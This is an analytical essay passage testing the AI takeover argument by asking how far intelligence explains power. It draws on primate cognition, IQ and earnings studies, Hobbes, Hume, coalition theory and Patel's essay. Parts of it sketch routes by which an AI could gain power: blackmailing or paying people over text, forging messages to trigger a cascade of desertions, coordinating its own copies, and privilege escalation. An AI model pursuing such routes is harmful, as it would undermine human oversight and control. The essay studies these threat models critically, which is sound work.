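Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies of this kind cannot separate the effects of species from those of upbringing. They list nine such studies, including this one. The children had grown up among people who pointed at things and handed them objects all day, while most of the apes had not. The apes also sat in cages, unlike the children. In an older study of whether apes and children could use a pointing gesture to find a hidden object, the children did better on average, but the two apes raised by people did about as well.

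If living in cages had lowered the apes' scores, it would presumably have lowered them on the physical tasks too, but the chimpanzees matched the children on those. Unfamiliarity with human gestures is harder to rule out, because it would mainly affect the social tasks. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with animals that had several times their experience. It does not show that adult chimpanzees reason about physical things as well as adult humans do. Herrmann and colleagues think that adults owe most of their distinctive abilities to what they absorbed from other people as children, but their experiment did not follow the children as they grew up to test this.

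The test may also be too crude to measure the differences that matter. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens.

Herrmann and colleagues mention another reading of their data. The children beat the apes at three of the four causality tasks, and those three all involved judging something before acting. The special human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be much closer to what most people mean by intelligence. And if raw intelligence is defined to include the ability to learn, a talent for learning from others is part of it anyway. Intelligence therefore remains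 part of the explanation of human power, but the experiment suggests that the ability to take in what others already knew mattered more than being better at solving problems alone.

### Cats, emus and castaways

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, used animals to argue against Bostrom in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked how Stephen Hawking would get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could have studied the cat's mind for years, but he could not have talked it into the carrier, and his disability prevented him from lifting it. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but that would not have depended on his intelligence. Cegłowski thinks an AI would be in much the same position as Hawking, since it would start out on a server with no body.

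The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an AI could hire someone over the internet to put the cat in the carrier, and that Einstein, with enough time, could have trained the cat with rewards. Most importantly, humans, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an AI could persuade, pay or blackmail them using only text.

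People are easier to influence than cats, but because they can understand an offer, they can also refuse it, report it to the police or ask who is paying. Hiring someone to move a cat is easy because hardly anybody objects to that, but it would be much harder to hire people to help overthrow their own government.

Cegłowski's next example is the "Emu War". In the 1930s, he says, Australia sent motorized troops with machine guns to massacre emus on behalf of struggling farmers, and the emus scattered into the landscape and won. He tells it as a joke, and the real campaign was smaller than he makes it sound. By the usual accounts, the army sent an artillery major and two soldiers to Western Australia in 1932 with two machine guns, and the major claimed slightly under a thousand kills. The government later paid hunters a bounty, and they killed tens of thousands of emus within months. Emus are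 still common in Australia, but Australians never did everything they could to get rid of them. The episode shows that a clever species can lose when it makes a small effort with the wrong tools, but it is little evidence of what would happen if that species were determined to win.

MIRI replies that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. People can also release male mosquitoes that are genetically modified to have only sons. The sons inherit the modification and also have only sons, until there are too few females to keep the population going. MIRI infers that something superhumanly good at science and engineering could come to dominate more quickly and more completely than humans have.

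These examples show human power over animals increasing, but the people who fought rats with clubs were presumably about as intelligent as the people who poison them, so the increase came from knowledge. MIRI also attributes humanity's growing dominance to accumulated knowledge and new technologies. Its conclusion follows only if more intelligence would produce new knowledge much faster. That is plausible where thinking is the slow part of research, but less so where experiments are.

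Cegłowski's best argument is that intelligence is spread across a whole civilization, and that people who worry about AI wrongly treat it as a property of single minds. He gives the example of *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. One of them is a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, but they never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski adds that if Intel's greatest chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again.

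### What AI systems could inherit

MIRI thinks this argument supports the opposite conclusion. Each computer in a server farm could run its own Einstein, and adding another would only take copying code. (Karnofsky's argument from numbers starts from the same fact.) When one Einstein learned a skill, the others could have it almost immediately. They would also start with everything humanity had already discovered, so they would be nothing like castaways.

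MIRI illustrates the difference with a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years. Those 100,000 visits are about as many as Britain's National Health Service (NHS) handles in 3.6 hours. An AI system trained on a single year of NHS data would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical experience. This calculation is generous because it equates reading a record with seeing a patient. A record leaves out much of what a doctor notices, and the system could not have asked the patient anything. Still, even a hundredth of that experience, about 500 years, would be far more than any doctor has.

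In Henrich's model, AI systems could avoid the problem that made culture so fragile for the Polar Inuit. A human apprentice learns a worse version of the master's skill, so α, which measures this loss, is large. Software can be copied exactly, so α is close to zero, and a few thousand AI systems would not lose skills merely because they were few. But improvement in the model comes from variation among copies, which β measures, so identical copies would have to make discoveries by other means, such as research.

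Grace, who is more skeptical than MIRI about takeover, also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. If so, she concedes, AI systems might be even better competitors if humans succeeded through culture than if they succeeded through individual intelligence. But she notes that not all knowledge is on the internet. People also inherit habits, customs, and objects with knowledge built into them. A factory's owner benefits from the thinking of the engineers who designed it, even if no one ever wrote that thinking down. AI systems might be able to learn these things too, but only if people give them access.

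### Which version of the analogy survives

The gorilla problem is unconvincing if it means that a single mind much smarter than ours would dominate us because it was smarter. No single human dominates gorillas just by being smarter. Even Alice, alone and unarmed in a forest, would be in more danger from a gorilla than it would be from her.

Clearer Thinking (2023) gives a better version of the argument. It attributes humanity's power to intelligence, learning and coordination together, and asks whether building AIs that were better than us at all three might put us in the position chimps are in now. This version fits the evidence from the Arctic, and it is about populations of AI systems rather than one genius.

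Vinding (2020) objects in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which cannot happen again. A participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* similarly says that AI systems may well become much better than people at passing on and accumulating knowledge, but that it isn't obvious how much this matters compared with the difference between doing it and hardly doing it.

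Even if Vinding is right that the step is unique, later steps could still be large. Alice and Bob both have culture, yet their lives differ enormously. MIRI points out that even small differences in technology have sometimes given one side in a human conflict a decisive advantage. During the long period Chapman describes, when humans were no match for their surroundings, an observer could have watched them for 100,000 years and concluded that whatever was special about their minds gave them little power. The ability to accumulate knowledge brought power only after humans had had time to accumulate it, and AI systems could need far less time.

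The greater weakness of the analogy is that gorillas could not use human inventions such as rifles. People could use many of the discoveries AI systems made, and would own the computers used to make them. Grace expects the work of AI systems that are only somewhat better than people to be sold throughout the economy, as most human work is, rather than kept as a private stock of knowledge. In that case, their discoveries would make people more powerful too. Gorillas also had no warning about humans and no way to organize against them.

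So the analogy works best for a population of AI systems that learned much faster than people, acted together, and either kept what they learned to themselves or discovered things that people could not understand well enough to use. Such a population could have roughly the same power over humans that humans have over gorillas. Its intelligence would explain the fast learning, but not why the systems acted together or why people let them keep what they learned to themselves.

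## Do the most intelligent people hold the most power?

Gorillas and humans differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of intelligence. People in the same country share its language, laws and technology, so if the cleverer ones regularly end up in charge, their intelligence probably has something to do with it. (Bostrom and Yudkowsky would still object that the gaps among people are tiny.)

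No test measures a person's power the way an IQ test measures cognitive ability. Researchers have instead studied income, occupation, political office and group leadership, which are all imperfect substitutes. For example, a dentist may earn more than a police chief, even though the police chief has the power to arrest people.

### Income and occupation

Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reprints his 2007 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covers Western studies that tested people's intelligence and recorded their success at least three years later. The table gives results from the studies he trusted most, where the average age was under 19 at the test and over 29 when researchers recorded success. The last column, based mostly on other samples, shows how well an index of the parents' education, occupation and wealth predicts the same outcomes.

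| Outcome | People (samples) | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with parents' status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 26,504 (20) | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Occupation | 43,304 (21) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Income | 29,152 (15) | 0.23 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.23 means that people one standard deviation above average in intelligence are, on average, 0.23 standard deviations above average in income. Squaring the correlations shows that intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in income and about 20% of the variation in occupation. These figures are already corrected for errors in the tests and in what people said about themselves.

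Income is hard to predict from anything, and even education, the best predictor in Strenze's comparison, had a correlation with it of only 0.29. The correlation between intelligence and income rises with age, from almost zero for people in their early twenties to about 0.3 for people in their late thirties. Grace cites rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. The extra income is a useful advantage, but it doesn't give them control over other people.

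### The highest earners

Intelligence could matter more at the top, where most of the power is, than it does on average across the whole population. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on a compulsory military test of cognitive ability, taken at 18 or 19, with their average wages between the ages of 35 and 45. Scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average, an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them, although, according to Linköping University (2023), they earned twice as much as the next 2%. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were also unrelated to ability.

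Luck could produce this result. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu (2012) in which simulated people with different levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most successful people in the model are often less skilled than the moderately successful ones. Highly skilled people are few, and they already succeed most of the time, so luck can't help them much. Suppose 5% of 1,000 fairly able people reach the top through luck, and half of ten brilliant people get there. The brilliant people are ten times as likely to reach the top, but 50 of the 55 people there are only fairly able.

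The Swedish result does not hold everywhere. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports a similar analysis of Finnish conscripts that found no plateau. Average scores were flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings, then rose, most steeply near the top. Of the top 1% of earners, 29% had scored in the highest of nine ability bands. Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. One possible reason is that his figures included business income, whereas the Swedish study used wages. The very highest wages in his data were also capped at a single figure, so the data can't show what happens within the top 1%.

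A later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024) confirmed the Finnish pattern and found nearly the same one in Norway, using data on over 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners. Their scores also varied less than those of other groups, and hardly any were very low, though some men with high scores earned very little.

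In all three countries, the studies find that the top 1% of earners are clearly above average in intelligence but mostly not geniuses. Their results differ on whether more intelligence still helps at the very top. The Finnish and Norwegian studies cover far more men, so the Swedish plateau may be specific to Sweden or to how the Swedish study measured wages. None of the three studies covers women or shows what distinguishes the few hundred most powerful people in a country from the thousands of surgeons and managers in its top 1%.

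### Office and leadership

Political office is closer to power than a high salary is. In *Who Becomes A Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) examined every municipal politician and national legislator in Sweden and found that politicians are, on average, significantly more able than the people they represent. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) similarly found that the chief executives of large Swedish companies had scored well above average, but not exceptionally, as conscripts. Grace describes the scores of elected representatives as a slightly shifted curve. If so, members of parliament are somewhat cleverer than average, but a great many people outside parliament are cleverer than most of them.

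Researchers have also studied who comes to lead small groups and how well they lead. The table gives average correlations with intelligence from several meta-analyses that Strenze collected. The three leadership correlations come from Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004).

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the group one leads | 14 | 0.33 |
| Promotions at work | 9 | 0.28 |
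| Becoming the leader of a group | 65 | 0.25 |
| Peers' ratings of one's leadership | 64 | 0.17 |
| Popularity in a group | 38 | 0.10 |
| Success in negotiation | 5 | 0.07 |
| Giving in to persuasion | 7 | −0.12 |

Intelligence seems to help leaders get results more than it helps them impress the people around them. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) found that ratings of leadership rise with intelligence but peak below the highest scores. One explanation is that people have trouble following a leader who thinks very differently from them. So when power depends on being chosen, a group that would do best under its cleverest member may still pick someone else.

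The figure for negotiation suggests that, among humans, the more intelligent negotiator has hardly any advantage. This is relevant to the social manipulation that Bostrom expects of a superintelligence. However, the figure comes from only 862 people, and two fairly intelligent negotiators may know most of the same tricks.

Strenze mentions a theory by Satoshi Kanazawa that would explain why intelligence helps so little here. Kanazawa thinks general intelligence evolved to solve new kinds of problems, while separate, older mental mechanisms handle ancient tasks such as finding food and getting along with others. A high IQ should then help someone pass an exam but not win friends. The low figures for popularity and negotiation fit the theory, but intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, which is presumably an ancient task too. The theory also has critics,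 but if it is right, we may learn little about machines from human careers, because machines lack the older mechanisms and would have to learn social skills some other way.

### The most powerful person in ten million

If intelligence helps at all, one might expect the most powerful people to be extraordinarily intelligent. Simple arithmetic shows why they need not be. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation r of 0.3, which is between Strenze's figures for income and occupation. (Technically, they are jointly normal.) Someone whose power is z standard deviations above average then has an expected IQ of

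100 + 15 × r × z

and the standard deviation of IQ among people with that much power is 15 × √(1 − r²).

The most powerful person in ten million is about 5.2 standard deviations above average in power. With a correlation of 0.3 between IQ and power, that person's expected IQ is 100 + 15 × 0.3 × 5.2, or about 123, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Many university students score that high. The most intelligent person in ten million has an IQ of about 178 but is expected to be only 0.3 × 5.2 = 1.56 standard deviations above average in power. About 600,000 of the ten million people, or 6%, are more powerful.

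Other correlations give different results, but even a strong one does not put the cleverest person in charge.

| Correlation | Expected IQ of the most powerful person | Expected power of the cleverest person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 108 | Top 30% |
| 0.3 | 123 | Top 6% |
| 0.5 | 139 | Top 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 155 | Top 0.014% |

Even if the correlation between intelligence and power were 0.7, far higher than in any of the studies above, about 1,400 people in a population of ten million would have more power than the most intelligent person could expect to have.

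An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast points out that "the physicists are not running the world" and suggests that extreme power may correlate less with abstract reasoning than with height. Intelligence can still have a real effect in a world that physicists don't run. In one example of such a world, the most powerful person has about a one in three chance of having an IQ above 130, compared with one in 44 for a random person, and a one in twenty chance of being below average. One reader of the essay argued that intelligence can strongly affect who gains power even if the most intelligent people don't gain the most, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

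But even if the whole correlation is due to intelligence causing power, intelligence contributes only about 0.5 (0.3 × 1.56) of the most powerful person's 5.2 standard deviations of power. The other 4.7 come from other factors, such as ambition, family, charm, timing and luck.

The data on earners can be used to check some of the example's assumptions. With a correlation of 0.3, the top 1% of earners should average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in ability, which is not far from the observed figure of about one. But the example also implies that ability varies as much among top earners as among people at any other earnings level, and in Finland it varied considerably less among top earners. A certain level of intelligence may therefore be close to a requirement for reaching the top, even if differences in intelligence above that level have little effect on who gets there.

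The example can also be used to argue for the power of a superintelligence. An agent that was average in everything else would need to be about 17 standard deviations above average in intelligence (5.2 divided by 0.3) to match the most powerful person in ten million. No human comes close to that, but a machine might. This calculation assumes that each extra standard deviation keeps adding the same amount of power, even far above the human range, where no one can test it on people. The assumption fails at an IQ of 115 if the Swedish plateau is real and general, but it holds at least as far as the top 1% of earners if the Finnish pattern is typical.

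### Is it really intelligence?

A correlation doesn't show that intelligence causes success. Strenze describes two rival explanations. One is that children of wealthy and educated parents have advantages that help them both on tests and in their careers. The other is that schools and employers use tests to select people, so a high score helps someone get a place or a job whether or not the ability it reflects is useful.

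Parents cannot be the whole explanation. If they were, parental status should predict success better than test scores do, but Strenze found that it predicts success about as well or slightly worse. Studies find that intelligence still predicts success after accounting for the parents' education, occupation and income, the number of siblings, and how much the parents encouraged schooling. Family background also still predicts success after accounting for intelligence. In Sweden, Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians were abler than average even after accounting for the family they came from, and that they came remarkably evenly from all social classes, which would be odd if family advantages explained their success.

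Schooling is harder to deal with, because it may raise test scores as well as incomes. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) avoids part of the problem by comparing earnings from age 20 to 65 with scores on tests taken at age ten, before the children could choose how long to stay in school. But if a clever child earns more as an adult because she went to university, it is unclear how much of the extra income is due to her intelligence. She may have learned something useful at university, or employers may just have been impressed by the degree.

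Intelligence can bring success because it solves problems, or because universities and employers reward high test scores. The difference matters for the takeover argument. Anything that can solve the problems should get the first benefit, but a machine would get the second only if universities and employers chose to reward machines too. Strenze found almost no direct research on how much of the correlation between intelligence and success comes from this kind of selection.

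Personality may account for some of the correlation too, because clever people tend to have more confidence and drive. The Finnish army also gave its conscripts a questionnaire with 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and the motivation to lead. Terviö found that the personality scores were related to earnings in almost the same way as cognitive ability, and that the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.41.

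### Whether clever people want power

All these figures could understate what intelligence can do, because many clever people aren't trying to gain power. Terviö cites a study of Finnish patents in which about 7% of the men with the highest scores on one part of the army's test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median. A woman who spends her life studying beetles when she could have run a ministry lowers the correlation between intelligence and power, but her choice doesn't show that intelligence is useless for gaining power.

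Ability and personality also lead people into different careers. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, found that cognitive ability and conscientiousness lead people to more education and high-paying jobs, while extraverts get less education and more work experience. Presumably more of the extraverts go into politics and sales. Another reader of the podcast essay claimed that a certain president would never have wanted the job if his IQ had been 30 points higher. This is a guess, but if it is true of many politicians, it would explain why so few geniuses hold office without implying that they would be bad at winning it.

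Grace looks at people's careers and draws a different conclusion. She notices that people who become hugely successful through their minds often do it by showing off their intelligence, like writers and comedians. Scientists and engineers use theirs to make decisions about the world, and less often become very rich or famous. She argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it should bring at least as much success as displaying it. She admits that the pattern may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners. She also measures success by fame and money, which many scientists don't pursue.

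The takeover argument concerns an AI that seeks power, so a better comparison would be among people who all want power equally. If clever people are less interested in power than others, the correlation in this group should be higher than 0.3. If they are more ambitious, as the Finnish questionnaire suggests they may be, it should be lower. General surveys of income and occupation can't test this, but researchers could do so by following people who said when young that they wanted to rule.

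### Clever nations

The economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence matters much more for nations than for individuals. As a Dwarkesh Podcast essay summarizes his work, a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. He argues that this is because much of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. Cleverer societies save more, cooperate more, and can organize the production of things as complicated as semiconductors. The essay gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and their work helped it build an empire.

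A stronger correlation among nations is not by itself evidence for this explanation. Luck, illness and family connections make individual incomes vary widely, but their effects largely cancel out in an average over millions of people. If each extra IQ point raised a person's income by 1% and nobody's intelligence benefited anyone else, the correlation could still be weak among individuals and strong among nations. To support Jones's explanation, an extra point would have to raise a nation's income by a larger percentage than it raises one person's.

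The data on national IQ are also in dispute. Many comparisons rely on averages that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen compiled. Critics object that some of these averages come from small groups who were not typical of their country, such as the pupils of a few schools, and that Lynn and Vanhanen filled gaps by estimating a country's IQ from its neighbors'. They add that people with little schooling score below their ability because they are less used to classrooms and printed puzzles. They consider the averages for poor countries, especially in Africa, too unreliable to use.

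Even accurate national averages would not show that intelligence makes countries rich, because richer countries have better schools, food and medicine, which can raise scores. The average score in the Finnish army's tests rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points, between men born in 1962 and men born in the mid-1970s. Genes can't have changed much in that time, so something in how Finns grew up or went to school must have raised the scores.

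Jones's explanation does not depend only on these data. A country with more good engineers plausibly becomes stronger even if the engineers themselves stay poor, and what is known about cumulative culture suggests the same. If so, a large population of AI systems could make somebody very powerful, though perhaps the firms or states that owned the systems rather than the systems themselves. The prediction in the podcast essay is that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, not that a single AI will outthink everyone.

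## Where does power over other people come from?

Differences in intelligence seem to explain only a small part of the differences in power among people. Political thinkers have tried for centuries to explain the rest, and many begin with the fact that nobody is strong or clever enough to control a country alone.

### The weak against the strong

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that nature makes people almost equal because the weakest man can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". For example, a weaker man can kill a champion wrestler in his sleep, and three ordinary men can probably hold the wrestler down while he is awake.

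Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, leaving aside science, which very few people have. He argued that prudence, or good judgement in practical matters, is only experience, and that people who spend the same time on the same things gain the same amount of it. He also noticed that nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than the crowd. He took this as further evidence of equality, since the usual sign of a fair distribution is that everyone is content with his share.

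A century of intelligence testing suggests that he exaggerated how equal people are. But his argument only requires that nobody be too far ahead for the others to threaten, and that seems true among humans.

Hobbes gives a good reason why no human genius rules by genius alone. The same may not be true of AI, because his argument is much weaker when applied to machines. If prudence is experience, as Hobbes says, a system whose copies pool what they learn could get centuries of it in a year. People also can't kill a program in its sleep, as they can a person. They can cut off the electricity to the building it runs in, which is perhaps the nearest thing to Hobbes's "secret machination", but they have to know which building it is and agree to do it.

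Hobbes also distinguished natural powers, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, from instrumental ones, such as riches, reputation and friends. People get instrumental powers by using their natural ones, or by luck, and then use them to get more. In the takeover argument, a machine starts with only natural powers and uses them to get instrumental ones in the same way.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied how the weak combine against the strong. African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies, and so do chiefdoms, kingdoms and states, but many small bands of foragers have no ruler. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) found equality in such varied settings that he thought people must be maintaining it on purpose, whereas other researchers had mostly attributed it to the bands' surroundings or social conditions. Followers share a dislike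 of bossy leaders and join forces to dominate them. A course summary from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville gives the guiding maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." According to a review in American Scientist of Boehm's later book *Hierarchy in the Forest*, followers control leaders through ridicule, criticism, ostracism and even execution.

The best hunter in a band may also be its cleverest talker, but if he starts giving orders, the others laugh at him, then ignore him, and in the worst case kill him. This takes intelligence, because they have to notice what he is doing, discuss it behind his back and agree on a response. The P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality* reproduces a passage in which Boehm suggests that this kind of equality developed only after humans became capable of purposeful, moralistic punishment.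 The others can keep the hunter in check because their ordinary intelligence, combined, outweighs his.

The existence of kings shows that the weak do not always win. Everyone in a band of thirty can see who is on whose side, but nobody can in a country of thirty million. Hobbes pointed out that even a large number of people cannot defend themselves if each follows his own wants and beliefs.

### Why the many obey

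David Hume, in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), was surprised at how easily a few people govern many. The governed always outnumber their governors, so the governed have force on their side, and the governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this applied even to tyrants. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers by their opinion, because he could not have fought them all.

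Hume distinguished between people's opinion that a government is good for them and their opinion that it has a right to rule. The second is now usually called legitimacy, the belief among those who obey that a ruler or institution has the right to command.

Two centuries earlier, Niccolò Machiavelli had considered belief a less reliable source of power. In *The Prince*, he wrote that armed prophets have conquered and unarmed ones have come to ruin. He thought people were easy to persuade but hard to keep persuaded, so a new ruler needed force for when they stopped believing. His example of an unarmed prophet was Girolamo Savonarola, a friar whose sermons gave him enormous influence over Florence from 1494. Four years later the public had turned against him, and the city hanged him and burned his body.

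An AI that gained influence by persuasion would be in much the same position as Savonarola until it had some power over people who no longer believed it. Machiavelli's rule has exceptions, though. Jesus was an unarmed prophet, and his followers eventually converted the Roman Empire, although that took more than three centuries and they had an emperor's help at the end. Hume's point about the sultan also applies to armed prophets. Force lets them rule without the good opinion of most people, but they still need the good opinion of the soldiers who fight for them.

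The sociologist Michael Mann named four sources of power in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). The last column of the table, which is not from Mann, gives some ways a clever newcomer might start to acquire each one.

| Source | What it consists of | How a clever newcomer might start |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Shaping what people believe and value | Write or preach well |
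| Economic | Organizing production and trade | Invent something and sell it |
| Military | Organizing violence | Advise a general or design weapons |
| Political | Running a state that regulates a territory | Win an election or an appointment |

Intelligence is not on Mann's list of sources of power, though it can help with all of them. A brilliant general without troops has no military power. He gets troops from someone who already has them, or by persuading or paying people to follow him. A newcomer's prospects are best where people trade or listen voluntarily.

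Mann also explained that the many rarely rise up because they are "organizationally outflanked". People who would like to resist usually have no organization of their own, while their rulers already have one. This helps explain why Boehm's coalitions fail in large societies. It also gives some support to the argument from numbers, because a million copies of an AI would have an organization from the start if they trusted each other.

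### A king and ten officials

Obedience can continue even when nobody wants it to. Suppose a king has ten officials who all hate him, and he survives as long as at least six obey. The table shows what an official gains or loses depending on whether he obeys and whether the king survives. If the king survives, an official keeps his salary if he obeyed and goes to prison if he didn't. If the king falls, an official who obeyed loses his job.

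| | King survives | King falls |
|---|---|---|
| Official obeys | 1 | −2 |
| Official disobeys | −5 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that an official assigns to the king's survival. He expects a payoff of p − 2(1 − p) from obeying and −5p from disobeying. Obeying is better if 3p − 2 > −5p, which means p > 1/4. An official who thinks the king has a one in three chance of surviving will therefore still obey.

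If each official expects the others to obey the king, he expects the king to survive, so he obeys too, and the king survives. If each expects the others to desert, they all desert, and the king falls. Both outcomes are stable because no official gains by being the only one to switch. The king's intelligence may be the same in both cases.

Now suppose the officials differ in courage. The first will desert whatever happens, the second will desert once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first desertion sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and soon the king has nobody left. Replace the second official with a slightly more cautious man who waits for two desertions. The first official deserts, nobody follows him, and the king rules on with nine. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a similar example in 1978, about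 a crowd that may or may not riot.)

A clever plotter doesn't need an army bigger than the king's if he can convince enough officials that the others are about to desert. This is one reason people who attempt coups hurry to seize broadcasting stations. An AI that could forge convincing messages from every official to every other might do this remotely. But officials who knew such forgeries were possible would trust messages less, and might wait to act until they could talk face to face.

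In another way the example is discouraging for him. The two groups of officials look almost identical from outside, and whether there is a revolution or a single resignation depends on one man's nerves. Reasoning alone cannot reveal how strong those nerves are, though access to that man's private messages might.

A plotter who brings down a king does not automatically become king. The officials have to agree on whom to obey next, and they will probably look for someone each expects the others to accept, such as the crown prince or the head of the army. They would be unlikely to choose an AI that nobody had heard of, however able it was, unless it worked through such a person.

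### Keeping a winning coalition

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a theory of rulers on a similar idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They argued that every country has a selectorate, the people who have a say in who rules. A ruler needs the support of only some of them, the winning coalition, and loses power if too many coalition members go over to a rival. The coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

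A simplified example shows why a small coalition can be loyal. Suppose a dictator has $100 million a year to spend, needs 1,000 supporters, and can choose them from a selectorate of 100,000. He could pay each supporter up to $100,000. A rival can promise them the same, but once in power he will also need only 1,000 supporters and can choose them from the same 100,000. If he chooses at random, someone who helped him has a one in a hundred chance of staying in the coalition. After any initial payment from the rival, the helper can therefore expect only about $1,000 a year. So the dictator can pay his supporters far less than $100,000 each, keep the difference, and still retain their support.

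If a leader needed 50,000 supporters, he could pay each of them at most $2,000, and each would have an even chance of a place in a rival's coalition. With so many people to please, he would do better to spend the money on roads and schools that everybody can use.

In the first case, the rival cannot make a promise that people will believe. Greater intelligence would not obviously solve this problem and might make it worse, since supporters have more reason to fear a rival who can outwit them once he no longer needs them. A machine might make more believable promises than a human if outsiders could inspect how it worked and check that it would keep its word, but researchers cannot yet read an AI system's intentions that reliably.

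The theory assumes that a ruler needs human supporters. Machines that replaced soldiers and officials would reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs, whether the ruler is a human or an AI.

### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes an argument about AI that is close to Hume's. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea of power, because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Go, for example, leaves out the authority to have an opponent arrested. In the real world, he argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority.

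Donald Trump lost the right to command the US armed forces when his first term as president ended at noon on January 20, 2021, and he regained it when his second began at noon on January 20, 2025. His intelligence presumably did not change much at either moment, so generals obeyed him because of the office he held.

That does not explain how Trump got the office back. He had to win a nomination and an election, which takes some skill at reading audiences, choosing allies and guessing what opponents will do. Persuasion, strategy and coalition-building all happen in the brain, so a good enough mind may be able to win authority. Patel accepts a version of this, saying that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he claims that companies are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that being good at such tasks is not strongly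 correlated with power.

Defenders of the takeover argument could count every skill that wins elections as intelligence, but that brings back the circularity problem. If they don't, it is an open question whether a system that excels at coding will also become excellent at winning trust. Among people, intelligence seems to help very little in negotiation. But chatbots learn from a vast amount of human writing, including speeches, sales letters and diplomatic history as well as code.

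*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, also replies to Patel, arguing that powerful people cannot raise their own intelligence much, so they hire all the physicists as the next best thing. The post concludes that power requires intelligence, but also courage and goals. It adds that computers don't need courage, will get goals from people, and can hire both humans and other AIs.

The first part shows that intelligence is worth paying for, but when a ruler hires a physicist, the power goes mainly to the ruler. In July 1945, about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms and a chance to surrender. The US dropped the bomb three weeks later. The scientists had intelligence, courage and a goal, but they lacked the authority to decide, which is what Patel says matters and what the post leaves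 out.

A reader who commented on Patel's essay offered what may be a better reply. AI systems can communicate with each other much more easily than with people, and a single AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. If power comes from getting many others to work with you, an AI might work with its own copies and need much less trust from humans. But the copies would still control only the machines, accounts and weapons that people had connected them to or that they could break into.

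### Keys and locks

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another forum essay, separates power that people hold by position, which it calls "keyholder" power, from power that they gain by skill. A rich man can spend his fortune because banks and companies respond to his passwords, signature and identity papers. Aragorn in *The Lord of the Rings* has many talents, but he becomes king mainly because he is the heir. People build this kind of power by arranging the world to be "full of locks to which you are the key".

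The essay's term for the second kind is "privilege escalation", which comes from computer security and describes a user with limited access tricking a system into granting more. On this view, intelligence is the general ability to do this, especially by routes nobody intended.

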